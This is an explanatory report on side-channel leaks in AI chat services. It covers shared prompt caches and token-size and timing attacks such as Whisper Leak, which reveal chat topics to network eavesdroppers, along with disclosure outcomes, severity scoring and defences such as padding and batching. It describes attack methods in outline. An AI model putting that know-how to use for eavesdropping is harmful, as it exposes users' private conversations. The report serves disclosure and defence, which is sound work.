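Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024. They sent a long string of random letters from one account, then a string with the same beginning from another, and compared the response time for the second string with that for a fresh random string. They repeated this 250 times per test and set a very strict statistical threshold to avoid mistaking a slow network for a leak.

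The researchers detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared a cache among all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, the leak affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. For their chat models, OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within each customer's organisation. Both companies had documented this, so the researchers did not count it as a vulnerability.

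In October 2024, Gu and colleagues sent their results to all eight companies and gave them 60 days before publication, though the paper did not appear until February 2025. By then, OpenAI had closed the leak in its embedding model. At least five companies made changes, but that total doesn't show how many fixed their leaks, because the paper's examples of changes include updates to documentation. Documenting a shared cache helps customers decide what to send but doesn't stop the cache from leaking.

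Later independent tests by Fahey suggest that one of the seven, Fireworks, separated its customers' caches. In November and December 2025, Fahey found no cache sharing between accounts that connected directly to OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks. A year earlier, Fireworks had shared its cache across all customers. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different models.

The same experiments found a new version of the problem in OpenRouter, a gateway that gives developers access to many providers through one account. By default, OpenRouter forwards all requests under its own credentials, so each provider treats OpenRouter's users as a single customer and lets them share a cache. On Groq, usage data showed cache hits between different OpenRouter accounts in 100% of tests. Fireworks showed a clear difference in timing, and OpenAI had cache hits in 4.8% of cases. The sharing stopped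 when OpenRouter's users supplied their own credentials for the provider.

Fahey contacted OpenRouter on 14 November, two days after the experiments began, and followed up on 12 December with a draft of the paper. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, which was then private. Fahey sent an invitation to view it but received no response. The paper appeared at a workshop in May 2026 and still described the leak as a current risk to OpenRouter's users. OpenRouter may have changed its system without telling Fahey, but there is no sign of this in the account.

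Nobody had clearly broken a rule. The providers kept their customers apart as promised, and OpenRouter passed requests along as its users expected. Fahey argues that both might miss the leak unless they tested for it specifically. Fahey's disclosure statement mentions only OpenRouter, although the preferred fix would also involve the providers. OpenRouter would label each request with a user identifier, and the provider would keep a separate cache for each user.

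### Why some reports led to fixes

The clearest successes were changes that one company could make on its own servers without asking its customers to do anything, such as padding and separating customers' caches. OpenRouter's leak is harder to close properly because two companies would have to act. The timing leak that Carlini and Nasr reported is also harder to close, because a service usually has to send its text more slowly or send extra data to hide its timing.

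But some companies did not add padding, even though it was an easy fix. Cloudflare had published its padding method in March 2024, including the name of the extra field, "p". Mistral added a field with the same name and purpose 18 months later, and every company that received the Whisper Leak report could have done the same. On the podcast, McDonald called padding "extremely cheap". Bar Or was less sure and said it does cost more money, but he thought it was worth it. The companies that did not add padding evidently disagreed or never considered it.

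How badly a company's models leaked may have influenced whether it fixed the leak. All four companies with named fixes hosted at least one of the eight models for which the attack produced no false alarms at 50% recall, compared with two of the other seven, DeepSeek and Groq. If the four fixes had been spread at random among the 11 companies, there would have been about a 5% chance of all four going to companies that hosted such a model. This is suggestive at best, because the pattern emerged only from looking through the results afterwards, and other companies may have made fixes that the researchers did not name.

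The same leak could lead to different decisions, even for the same model. Microsoft and DeepSeek both hosted DeepSeek's R1, and the attack worked almost perfectly on both versions. Microsoft's fix covered its Azure-hosted models, but McDonald and Bar Or do not credit DeepSeek with a fix.

The reporter's standing seems to have mattered less than one might expect. A university team persuaded most of the companies it contacted to act within a month, while Microsoft's researchers, who had a professional response team, got no reply to some of their messages. A working bug bounty programme may help. OpenAI, Cloudflare and Quora all paid bounties for the token-length report, and Weiss and colleagues list all three as having fixed the leak. But companies that take outside reports seriously are also more likely to set up such a programme, and Weiss and colleagues don't say which channel they used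 to contact the four companies that didn't reply.

A company can reduce a leak without answering the person who reported it. Anthropic did not reply to Weiss and colleagues in 2024, but when McDonald and Bar Or tested Claude 3 Haiku in 2025, it was sending about six tokens in each message, which hides the length of each token. They suspect that providers group tokens to cut down on network messages or screen updates rather than for security, but an outside researcher could not tell whether the report had influenced the grouping. McDonald and Bar Or's classifier still did fairly well against the model, so the grouping had not solved the problem.

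## Does such a leak count as a vulnerability, and how serious is it?

Companies that received the same report reached opposite decisions, and they could have done so in good faith. Engineers usually judge a flaw by whether it violates a security promise, and nobody has settled what AI chat providers promise about the size and timing of their packets.

The CVE Program runs the system of public identifiers for known flaws. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers behaviour that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

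A leak of chat topics harms confidentiality, so the first part seems easy to satisfy. People can disagree about the word "implicit". A provider might argue that its policy was to encrypt chats with TLS, which it did. A user might reply that the policy was surely to keep strangers from learning what people ask. McDonald and Bar Or side with the user when they write that Whisper Leak undermines the confidentiality people expect from TLS, but they also write that it isn't a cryptographic flaw in TLS. Both statements can be true, because people may expect more from TLS than its designers offered.

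### What the internet standards offer

RFC 8446 (Rescorla, 2018) was the current TLS 1.3 specification when the token-length attack and Whisper Leak became public. It lets a sender pad any message up to the maximum size. The sender can also transmit messages that contain only padding, to hide when it has nothing to send.

Padding is optional in TLS, so a provider that streams unpadded tokens complies fully with the standard. Rescorla calls the choice of when and how much to pad "a complex topic" and leaves it out of the specification, but suggests that it may be better to pad in the application if it has its own way of doing so. The 2026 edition, Rescorla's RFC 9846, attaches its warning about message length directly to the stated goal of confidentiality. Compliance doesn't make the chat service secure, since Rescorla leaves leaks of this kind for applications to handle.

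The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops TLS, has taken a firmer position on collecting such data. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) records the IETF's consensus that indiscriminate, very large-scale surveillance is an attack on privacy, and it lists traffic analysis among the methods, specifically mentioning timing and packet sizes. An "attack" here means behaviour that subverts the intent of the people communicating, without their agreement. The observer's motive doesn't matter, because a criminal and a government agency would use the same technique and a protocol can't distinguish between them.

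An internet provider that ran Whisper Leak on all its subscribers would fit this description well, but a stranger running it in a café would not, because the surveillance would be too small. An attack on the network also isn't automatically a vulnerability in a product. Farrell and Tschofenig write for people who design IETF protocols, and they acknowledge that the IETF neither controls how companies deploy its protocols nor standardises every layer above them. They accept that protocols will always disclose some private information, but they ask designers to be able to explain how they took monitoring into account. A chat provider that declined to act could meet that standard, but only if it had considered the report and weighed the risk.

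The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities, also covers this kind of leak. It has an entry for observable discrepancies, where outsiders can learn something secret from differences in how a product behaves, and a narrower entry for differences in timing. Packet sizes seem to fit the general entry, and the leak from speculative decoding fits the timing one. This makes it hard to argue that side channels are too exotic to count. But a weakness becomes a vulnerability only if someone can exploit it in a real product, so a matching entry doesn't establish that a particular service is vulnerable.

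### Identifiers for flaws on a company's own servers

A CVE identifier lets everyone refer to the same flaw by the same name. Organisations have traditionally used these identifiers to find out which of their machines need a patch, but this works less well for a service that only the provider can repair. In 2018, CVE did not cover flaws in cloud services. *CVE and Cloud Services, Part 1* (Seifried and Chin, 2018), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, examines this exclusion.

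The exclusion no longer applies. The CVE Program's current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, forbid the organisations that assign identifiers from basing a decision solely on the type of technology, such as cloud services or AI. If a flaw affects only hosted services, its record carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". The rules' revision history implies that the ban dates from May 2024 or earlier, well before anyone reported Whisper Leak.

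Many hosted flaws still never receive an identifier, mostly because the company concerned usually decides first whether to assign one. Software and service companies often assign identifiers for their own products, and the rules give the most appropriate assigner the first opportunity. An assigner must not issue an identifier for a flaw that nobody intends or expects to make public, so a company that quietly repairs its servers has none to issue. The rules do recommend publication when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when someone outside the company needs to act or assess the risk. But a company can easily conclude that its customers have nothing to do once it has fixed its servers.

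Some companies go further than they have to. SecurityWeek reported that Google Cloud would assign identifiers to critical flaws in its products even when customers did not need to act. A leak of chat topics would probably not count as critical, so this policy is unlikely to cover it.

Once a flaw is public, an assigner with reasonable evidence that it exists should give it a CVE identifier, whether or not a fix is available. If the company refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body in the CVE Program must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another organisation to assign the identifier. A provider that declined to fix Whisper Leak therefore could not have blocked an identifier just by refusing to assign one, although somebody would have had to request it.

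In the main accounts of the two attacks, McDonald and Bar Or give no vulnerability identifier for Whisper Leak, and Cloudflare gives none for the token-length attack. Cloudflare still calls the problem a vulnerability and describes "fully patching" it. Another company may have obtained an identifier separately.

It isn't obvious how many identifiers Whisper Leak should have. When several products are vulnerable because they use the same specification, the answer depends on whether that specification can be used safely:

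- If there is a secure way to use it, each vulnerable implementation gets its own identifier.
- If there is no secure way, all of them share one.
- If the assigner is unsure, each should get its own.

Someone who thinks padding makes streaming over TLS safe would give each provider its own identifier, while someone who thinks sizes and timing will always reveal something would issue one for all of them. Providers have the same disagreement about whether the leak is their fault. When in doubt, the rules favour separate identifiers.

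Separate CVE identifiers would also have shown customers which services still leaked, because every CVE record must list at least one product that is affected or might be. For a flaw that customers can't patch, that information is probably the main practical benefit of an identifier.

The rules also let an assigner decide that something people once tolerated is now a vulnerability. The CVE Program's example is protocols that send data unencrypted. If an assigner still can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should lean towards issuing an identifier so that people can discuss the problem. Under these rules, the case for treating Whisper Leak as a vulnerability is fairly strong, at least for the services on which the attack worked well.

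### Scoring the leak

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a few judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. McDonald and Bar Or don't give a CVSS score, but the version 3.1 formula is simple enough to calculate by hand.

The attacker works over a network, needs no account on the service, and doesn't need the victim to click on anything. The complexity is high, because the attacker first has to get into a position to see the victim's traffic. The formula assigns a number to each of these choices and multiplies them:

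exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 (network) × 0.44 (high complexity) × 0.85 (no privileges) × 0.85 (no user interaction) = 2.22

The attack doesn't alter data or interrupt the service, so its impact depends only on the loss of confidentiality. CVSS rates this loss as none, low (0.22) or high (0.56).

impact if low = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41

impact if high = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

The score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to the next tenth. This gives 3.7 if the confidentiality loss is low and 5.9 if it is high. In CVSS, scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are "low" and scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are "medium", so the leak's label depends on whether the assessor judges the confidentiality loss to be low or high.

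Either "low" or "high" is a defensible rating. The eavesdropper learns only the topic of the conversation, and such limited information suggests "low". But CVSS also allows "high" when the attacker gets only some of the protected information, if its disclosure has a direct and serious impact. For example, if a person asks a chatbot about ending a pregnancy where that is a crime, the topic alone reveals what they need to keep secret. The case for "high" is stronger for the token-length attack, which sometimes recovers sentences, than for Whisper Leak.

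Other scoring choices are also debatable. Someone considering only the café might score the attacker as "adjacent", meaning on the same local network. Someone considering an internet provider, which already carries the traffic, might rate the complexity as low. That rating is hard to defend, because CVSS gives needing to get onto the network path as an example of high complexity, but it shows how much the score can vary.

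| Attacker's position | Complexity | Score if confidentiality loss is low | Score if it is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same local network | High | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Anywhere on the network path | High | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Anywhere on the network path | Low | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Two competent engineers could therefore score the same leak at 3.1 and 7.5, and the second score counts as "high" severity.

The formula also leaves out much of what makes this leak worrying. The base score is the same whether an attacker can watch one person or ten million. It doesn't reflect whether the victim or the provider could notice the attack, so passive observation that leaves no trace scores no higher than an intrusion that shows up throughout the server's logs. It also doesn't account for recordings that an observer keeps and analyses years later.

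CVSS accounts less well for harm that depends on where the user lives. An organisation can adjust a score for its own circumstances. Setting its need for confidentiality to "high" would raise the 3.7 to 4.4 and the 5.9 to 7.7. A hospital could do this for its staff's chats, but a dissident using a free chatbot has no security team to do it, and the provider is likely to use one score for users in every country. CVSS measures the severity of a flaw, not the risk to a particular person, so it's a poor guide to priorities when that risk varies so much between users.

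Microsoft rated Whisper Leak as moderate. Moderate ranks above low and below important and critical on the four-level scale Microsoft normally uses for its own products. The rating is roughly in line with a CVSS score of 5.9, but the two scales are separate, and McDonald and Bar Or don't explain how Microsoft reached its rating.

That single rating also covered models with very different levels of exposure. At 5% recall, the projected precision of the attack on Azure-hosted models ranged from 0.1% for Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 model to 100% for DeepSeek's R1. Even if the 100% figure is a large overestimate, "moderate" looks too high for Phi and possibly too low for R1. Microsoft deployed a fix anyway, and a moderate rating is reason enough to schedule one.

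### The case for declining

McDonald and Bar Or don't say why some providers refused, so the arguments below are ones a provider could reasonably make. Some of the companies may have had other reasons.

The leak is inherent in unpadded streaming over TLS, which is the application's choice. Cloudflare's padding obscured the sizes without any change to TLS. This counters the argument a provider could make that the leak is inherent in TLS and leaves nothing to fix in its own product, though McDonald and Bar Or partly support that argument by blaming common industry practices.

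The padding built into TLS is less convenient than it sounds. Kicinski (2026), in a message to Linux kernel developers, quoted a proposal to add this padding to the kernel's own implementation of TLS 1.3, which did not support it. The proposal was for data storage equipment, not chatbots. Elsewhere in the discussion, a developer doubted that the group could design the feature sensibly without knowing "at least one potential attack". The reply was that traffic analysis was the attack, and that the hard part was choosing a padding policy that kept performance acceptable. Padding every message to the maximum size would give stronger protection but add much more overhead. These difficulties are good reasons for a chat provider not to wait for TLS software to solve the problem, but they don't excuse it from padding its own messages.

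The attacker's need for a privileged position on the network is also not enough to dismiss the leak, because TLS exists to protect people from exactly this attacker. Rescorla intends TLS's security properties to hold even against someone with complete control of the network. A provider could object that Cloudflare lists such a position as one of the two main requirements for the token-length attack, but the same argument would let it dismiss a complaint that it sent chats with no encryption at all.

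The argument gives some support for a lower severity score, and it is already reflected in CVSS through a high attack complexity rating. It is a weaker reason to do nothing, because the observers with the best access include governments and internet providers, which could also do the most harm.

Doubts about whether the attack works in practice are a better reason to decline. The published precision figures rest on a small test, real traffic is messier than laboratory traffic, and some services leak much less than others. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the projected precision is about 0.1%, so an eavesdropper would flag roughly a thousand chats for every real target. For Mistral's two models, the tests produced no false alarms at all at 50% recall. Two companies in these positions could read the same report carefully and make different decisions. (Whether Amazon declined is not public knowledge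 in McDonald and Bar Or's account.)

But a provider that relies on this argument should have tested its own service, as Cloudflare did. The attack is also likely to become more reliable. McDonald and Bar Or's classifiers improved with more data, and Farrell and Tschofenig note that techniques once limited to extremely well-funded organisations tend to become widely accessible. A provider that declined in 2025 because the attack was too unreliable would need to check again from time to time.

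Rescorla warns that robust defences against traffic analysis will probably delay packets and increase traffic. McDonald and Bar Or tested a defence that inserts fake packets among the real ones, which typically doubles or triples the volume of traffic. A company with a very large number of users could reasonably refuse to pay for that, especially if the defence only reduces the leak. Random padding would be harder to refuse on the same grounds, because it is much simpler to add. An incomplete defence can still be worthwhile. Farrell and Tschofenig count a measure as mitigation if it makes surveillance significantly more expensive, even if it doesn't prevent surveillance.

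Cost also affects whether a flaw is worth repairing, not whether it exists. A provider could acknowledge the vulnerability, publish a low severity score with its reasons, and decide not to fix it. Users who disagreed with the score could then ask their sensitive questions elsewhere.

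## Can the leak be closed, and how is a fix checked?

If a provider sent messages of one fixed size at fixed intervals, whatever the model was writing, an observer would learn little more than how long the reply took. McDonald and Bar Or say that this combination gives strong protection but uses a lot of bandwidth and adds a lot of delay. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral chose random padding, which adds less overhead but hides less.

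*Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) sorts defences by whether they change the traffic's size, timing or direction. If a provider changes only one of these, an attacker can still use the others.

### Random padding

Cloudflare streams each token inside a small labelled record. To hide the token's length, it added a field called "p" containing a string of random length. In Cloudflare's sample stream, " a" has 29 characters of padding and " southern" has two, so the shorter token produces the longer message. Mistral also calls its field "p", while OpenAI and Azure call theirs "obfuscation".

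Random padding hides one token much better than it hides a long run of them. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 36 characters to each message, with every length equally likely. The standard deviation of the padding is

√((37² − 1) / 12) ≈ 10.7 characters

which swamps the difference between a short token and a long one. But the randomness averages out. Over 100 tokens, the uncertainty in the average message size is only about 10.7 / √100, or 1.1 characters, so an observer might still be able to tell a passage full of long words from one full of short words. The number of messages and the gaps between them also stay the same. McDonald and Bar Or likewise suspect that timing and cumulative sizes account for the leak that remains after padding.

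They tested padding on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, hosted on Azure. They recorded new traffic with padding on and off, and used LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees, on both sizes and timing. Padding lowered the AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9%. If it had hidden the sizes completely, the score should have fallen to roughly what timing alone gives, which was 77.2% for the same model and classifier in their main experiment. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different recordings, but it suggests that the padded sizes still leaked some information.

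In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) measured how well different amounts of padding protect against their attack on 50 known prompts. Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes reduced the attack's accuracy to the level of guessing but multiplied the payload by 230. Adding a random 0 to 48 bytes multiplied the payload by at most 8.7. This smaller padding brought accuracy close to guessing for two types of speculative decoding, but for a third type, accuracy fell from 100% to between 27% and 34%, so the attacker could still identify some prompts.

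These multiples overstate the increase in traffic because Wei and colleagues count only the text and leave out the rest of each packet, which was about 91 bytes in Cloudflare's captures. With those bytes included, fixed-size padding would multiply traffic by about 12, and random padding would add about 25%. A 500-token reply with fixed-size padding would be a little over half a megabyte. Few users would notice the extra data, but a company serving many millions of chats a day would.

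Padding each token to the same length also leaves a leak when a service uses speculative decoding. Such a service may send one token in one packet and four in the next, depending on how many it predicted correctly, and the packet size shows how many tokens are inside. Wei and colleagues still identified more than half of the prompts under these conditions. A provider that uses speculative decoding needs to pad the whole packet.

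### Batching and fake packets

Batching makes an observer's data coarser. If the server waits until it has five tokens and sends them together, the observer gets one size and one time instead of five of each. Batching also delays the text and makes it appear in small jumps. In the traffic that Pouryousef and colleagues recorded, the typical gap between packets ranged from 19 to 52 milliseconds, depending on the model. At one token per packet, the first token in a batch of five would wait between 76 and 208 milliseconds for the other four.

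A provider can avoid this delay by leaving the real packets alone and inserting fake ones among them. McDonald and Bar Or simulated this on recorded traffic, with fake packets of realistic sizes at random intervals. The fake packets typically doubled or tripled the amount of traffic.

| Defence | Where tested | AUPRC before | AUPRC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini on Azure, live traffic | 97.5% | 92.9% |
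| Batches of five tokens | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, simulated | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Fake packets | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, simulated | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These results are close to a worst case, because McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini for being both very exposed and unusually hard to protect. Batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tested, and they don't know why GPT-4o mini was different. Fake packets also worked better on some models. They lowered the score of a classifier that used only packet sizes from 90.0% to 72.1% on xAI's Grok 3 mini, but made no useful difference on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

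The simulations may overstate how well batching works. Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99% against them. It scored 84% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent nearly 18 at a time.

*NetEcho* also tested adding fake packets, which were copies of real ones inserted at random points. It reports that adding up to 20% more packets reduced the attack's topic accuracy by an average of 2%, though the effect varied widely. At the 20% level, accuracy stayed at about 90% or higher in four of six tests but fell to 77% and 30% in the other two. With 50% more packets, accuracy dropped to about 23% against DeepSeek's API but was still between 82% and 90% against a chatbot built on GPT. A provider would have to measure the effect on its own service.

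### Sending at a constant rate

Carlini and Nasr proposed a defence against timing leaks in which the server sends one message at fixed intervals. If no token is ready, it sends an empty message, and if several are ready, it sends one and keeps the rest for later messages. An observer then can't use the gaps between messages to tell which tokens were easy to predict.

The added delay and bandwidth depend on the interval between messages. Sending a message every 10 milliseconds caused essentially no delay but raised bandwidth by 50% to 300%, because many messages were empty. With one every 80 milliseconds, at least 90% of messages carried real text, so bandwidth rose by less than 10%, but each token arrived 4 to 13 milliseconds late.

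Sending one token every 80 milliseconds adds little overhead, but this depends on how fast the model writes, because that rate is only 12.5 tokens a second. If a model produced a token every 19 milliseconds, like the fastest in the 2026 recordings, a 500-token reply would take 40 seconds to arrive even though the model finished it in under 10. A provider with a fast model would need a shorter interval or several tokens in each message.

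Sending messages at a constant rate also leaves their sizes visible, so they need padding to a common length. Even then, the end of the stream shows roughly how long the reply was, unless the server keeps sending empty messages after the model has finished.

### How can 92.9% be "no longer a practical risk"?

Microsoft says it verified that Azure's padding reduces the attack to "levels we consider no longer a practical risk". This can be true even with an AUPRC of 92.9%, because that score comes from tests in which questions about money laundering are common. They would be rare in the real traffic an internet provider would search.

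Suppose a classifier catches half of the target chats and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a test with equal numbers of target and other chats, 98% of flagged chats are targets. With one target for every 10,000 other chats, only 0.5% are. A classifier can therefore have an excellent AUPRC on the balanced test and still be a poor tool for mass surveillance.

However, this argument also applies to the unpadded service. In the main Whisper Leak experiment, before Azure had any padding, the best classifier for the same model, GPT-4o mini, had an AUPRC of 93.4%. Its projected precision was 100% at 5% recall but only 2.3% at 10% recall, so by this measure the attack was already close to impractical. McDonald and Bar Or give no precision figures for padded traffic, so readers can't tell how much the fix changed. They also describe Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku as still at "substantial risk" with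 a score of 91.2%, which is lower than the padded Azure score. Scores from separate recordings aren't strictly comparable, but an AUPRC in the low nineties evidently isn't enough to determine whether a risk is practical.

Their wording is more careful than the blog post's. They write that padding *likely* removes the practical risk "under current attack techniques", and that better attacks could change this.

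The number of false alarms on padded traffic would largely settle whether Microsoft's conclusion is right. About 2,300 background chats, the probable size of each original test, are enough to show that a classifier often raises false alarms, though too few to show that it almost never does. Suppose the classifier wrongly flagged 23 of 2,343 background chats at 20% recall. The true rate would then almost certainly be above 0.6%, and precision in the one-in-10,000 scenario would be no better than about 0.3%. If Microsoft's test gave a similar result, its conclusion is right for that classifier and a single chat, and Microsoft could show this by publishing the counts. If the classifier raised no false alarms at 20% recall, the conclusion would be in serious doubt.

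A fair test would also use a stronger attacker. The published padding result is for LightGBM only. Without padding, a BERT-based classifier, adapted from a small language model, did better than LightGBM on this model and improved the most with extra training data. The test should also include several chats from the same person.

*NetEcho* partly supports Microsoft's optimism. With padding, the attacker in its simulation could identify topics only from the number of tokens that arrived together. For GPT-4o's API, topic recognition on medical chats was then 11%, against 10% for guessing. For DeepSeek's chatbot, it was 73%, because the model produces several tokens at once in a pattern that depends on the text. Padding could therefore fix the leak almost completely at one company and only partly at another.

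### When the fix stops at somebody else's server

Many people reach a language model through another company's application, such as a medical assistant built on GPT. The model provider sends its reply to that company's server, which decrypts it, extracts the text without the padding, and sends the text to the user's browser over a new encrypted connection. Someone on the user's Wi-Fi sees only this second connection, where the application typically sends one unpadded token at a time.

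Batching can disappear in the same way. The provider may send tokens in pairs, but common software for building chat pages splits them again so the text flows smoothly. *NetEcho* surveyed seven ways of deploying an AI application and measured how often an attacker could pick the right topic out of ten.

| Deployment | Defence at the time | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | None | 98% | 93% |
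| DeepSeek's API | One to three tokens per packet | 94% | 89% |
| OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's own chatbots | Batching and padding | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o's API | About two tokens per packet | 73% | 81% |
| Another developer's chatbot built on GPT | Batching, lost before it reaches the user | 92% | 89% |
| Chatbot behind a relay that pads | Padding, lost before it reaches the user | 92% | 90% |
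| API on a developer's own server | Varying number of tokens per packet | 87% | 86% |

The chatbot built on GPT leaked more than the GPT API itself, at least for these topics. An application can therefore undo a defence without its developer knowing about the problem.

*NetEcho* counts only the third row as fully defended. The researchers based this on seeing packets of several thousand bytes in the traffic, and did not run their topic test against it. Large packets are a good sign, but the results for Gemini's API show that they don't prove a service is safe.

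The researchers say developers of the other applications face two obstacles: popular frameworks such as Next.js have no built-in support for padding, and a non-standard message format can break existing software. Cloudflare's extra field required no changes from customers, which suggests the second problem is manageable. But each developer still has to add padding to the connection to its own users.

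The row for GPT-4o's API is probably out of date. According to OpenAI's API documentation from February 2026, streamed replies include the obfuscation field by default. Developers can switch it off to save bandwidth "if you trust the network links between your application and the OpenAI API". The option was still documented in May 2026. The person chatting can't control this setting and usually has no way of knowing about it. The advice also covers only the link to OpenAI, so a developer could follow it and still expose users on the link between the application and its users.

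Cloudflare also applies its padding by default. Microsoft describes the fields that Azure and Mistral added, but not whether customers can turn them off.

### Defences proposed in 2026

Pouryousef and colleagues tested two measures that don't require changing the network traffic. Their accuracy at identifying which of ten models was answering fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when they reworded the prompts, and to between 75% and 89% when they changed how random the model's output was. Both measures hide the model's identity, which is less sensitive than the conversation's topic. The classifier was trained on the original settings, so an attacker who also trained it on reworded prompts might recover some of the lost accuracy.

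Their results on teams of agents give reason not to rely on padding. The researchers removed all information on packet sizes and data volumes from the classifier's input, which is roughly what perfect padding would do. The classifier still identified which of ten tasks a team was working on 54% to 59% of the time, using only timing and the back-and-forth pattern. They conclude that a defence has to reshape the traffic as a whole.

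*Mirage* (2026) addresses the shared-cache leak, in which a fast response reveals another user's prompt. Delaying the first token of a fast response may not be enough, because the model keeps generating tokens during the wait, and these pile up behind the first and can reveal the delay. *Mirage* records when each piece of text left the processor and shifts the timing of the stream. When an attacker sends several guesses at once, it also holds the responses as a group, because their order of arrival would otherwise show which guess was right.

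Ordinary requests aren't grouped this way, because the system holds back only responses to what looks like an attack. A provider can't be this selective about leaks in network traffic, because an eavesdropper sends no requests for the system to flag. The provider has to protect every chat, which adds overhead each time.

No one appears to have published an independent retest of the padding that OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral or xAI deployed. The 2026 recordings don't test it, because Pouryousef and colleagues ran all the models themselves. The best public evidence for a deployed fix is still Microsoft's test of its own service.

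### What would make a fix checkable

Anyone with an account can look at a raw stream and see whether it contains a padding field. Testing whether the padding works is harder, and the provider first has to say what the padding is meant to achieve. OpenAI describes its field as a mitigation for "certain side-channel attacks", a claim that no test could confirm or refute. A testable claim would name the observer, the connection and the target. For example, a provider could claim that someone recording the traffic between a user's browser and its chatbot can't find one chat about a chosen subject among 10,000 with better than 1% precision at 20% recall.

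The tester then has to attack the repaired service with a classifier trained on its traffic. A classifier trained before the repair may fail only because the traffic has changed, and a real attacker could retrain it. When Carlini and Nasr tried to tell two known prompts apart on Claude 3 Opus, their timing attack succeeded only 60% of the time, barely better than chance, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. They then used packet sizes to estimate how many tokens each packet held, corrected the timing, and reached 100%. A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have wrongly reported that grouping tokens worked.

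The before and after measurements should come from the same period, as they did in Microsoft's padding test. Without padding, LightGBM scored 91.3% against Azure's GPT-4o mini in the main Whisper Leak experiment and 97.5% in the later one. This six-point gap, which may partly reflect how the researchers balanced the data, is larger than the measured effect of the padding. If the researchers had compared the padded traffic with their original recordings, the padding would have seemed to make the leak slightly worse. A published result should also give the number of background chats and the false alarms at each level of recall, so that readers can calculate the precision.

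Test results go out of date quickly, because a new model, a different form of speculative decoding or a change in how the server groups tokens can reopen the leak even if the padding is unchanged. Carlini and Nasr found that their attack worked better on each later version of GPT-4 that they tested, apparently because OpenAI kept making the model more efficient. A provider could rerun the test whenever it changes how it serves a model, much as it already checks speed and reliability. Collecting the data need not be expensive. *NetEcho* reports spending about $40 on initial queries to DeepSeek and OpenAI. Developers who build on a provider's model would have to test their own applications, since the provider's test doesn't cover the connection between those applications and their users.

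## Do providers' reporting rules cover and protect this research?

An outside researcher who tests a chat service for traffic leaks has to run thousands of chats and then persuade the company to take the results seriously. Most providers publish rules for testing and reporting in a disclosure policy or a bug bounty programme, often on a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which receives reports for the company. The rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't mention traffic analysis, so a researcher has to infer from more general wording whether it is covered.

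Anthropic issued its current bounty rules in May 2026. xAI shares a programme with the social network X, whose rules date from March 2025. xAI also has its own reporting instructions. For OpenAI, the table combines bounty rules from July 2024, which may have changed since, with later policies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws go to | Bugcrowd | HackerOne | X's HackerOne programme, or email |
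| Model behaviour goes to | A feedback form, or a separate safety bounty | A separate email address, or a bounty by application | A separate email address |
| Wording closest to a traffic leak | Covers threats to confidentiality | Excludes TLS weaknesses without a working proof | Excludes speculative harm and outside protocols |
| First response | 3 business days | 3 business days | 2 business days |
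| Publication | After OpenAI agrees, with a 90-day aim in the 2024 rules | After written confirmation, with no time limit | After X closes the report |
| Safe harbour | Yes | Yes, at Anthropic's discretion | None in the rules themselves |

Google intends its general reward programme to cover any Google web service that handles "reasonably sensitive user data", which a chatbot surely does. It launched a separate AI programme in October 2025. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes two Google managers admitting that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" before then. In December 2024, Microsoft was offering $4,000 to $30,000 for flaws in Copilot, under a separate safe-harbour policy. The Azure-hosted models that leaked in 2025 are a different product, so a report about them would presumably go to another part of Microsoft.

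### Exclusions that could catch a traffic leak

Anthropic excludes "missing best practices in SSL/TLS configurations, without a working proof of concept". (SSL is the predecessor of TLS.) Unpadded streaming could be called a missing best practice, since padding is optional in TLS. But recorded traffic, together with a classifier that recognises topics in it, should count as a working proof of concept.

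Anthropic also doesn't reward reports of "widely publicized" zero-day vulnerabilities that have no patch, and this exclusion may be harder to get around. Whisper Leak has been public since November 2025, so if Anthropic hasn't fixed it, a new report could be excluded, although the company probably had flaws in other firms' software in mind. Anthropic also pays only for the first report of a problem. Researchers therefore have much more to gain from finding a new leak than from checking whether a company has fixed a known one.

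X excludes issues in "software or protocols not under X control", and xAI excludes "Highly speculative reports about theoretical damage". A hurried reviewer could apply the first exclusion to TLS and the second to a projection about one target in 10,000 chats. A researcher could reply that xAI controls how it packages its own text, and could demonstrate the attack on xAI's traffic. X's rules were already in force when xAI fixed Whisper Leak in August 2025, so they evidently didn't prevent the fix. But a report from Microsoft may have received more attention than most.

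Many bounty programmes exclude attacks that require a position on the network. Neither Anthropic nor xAI lists this exclusion.

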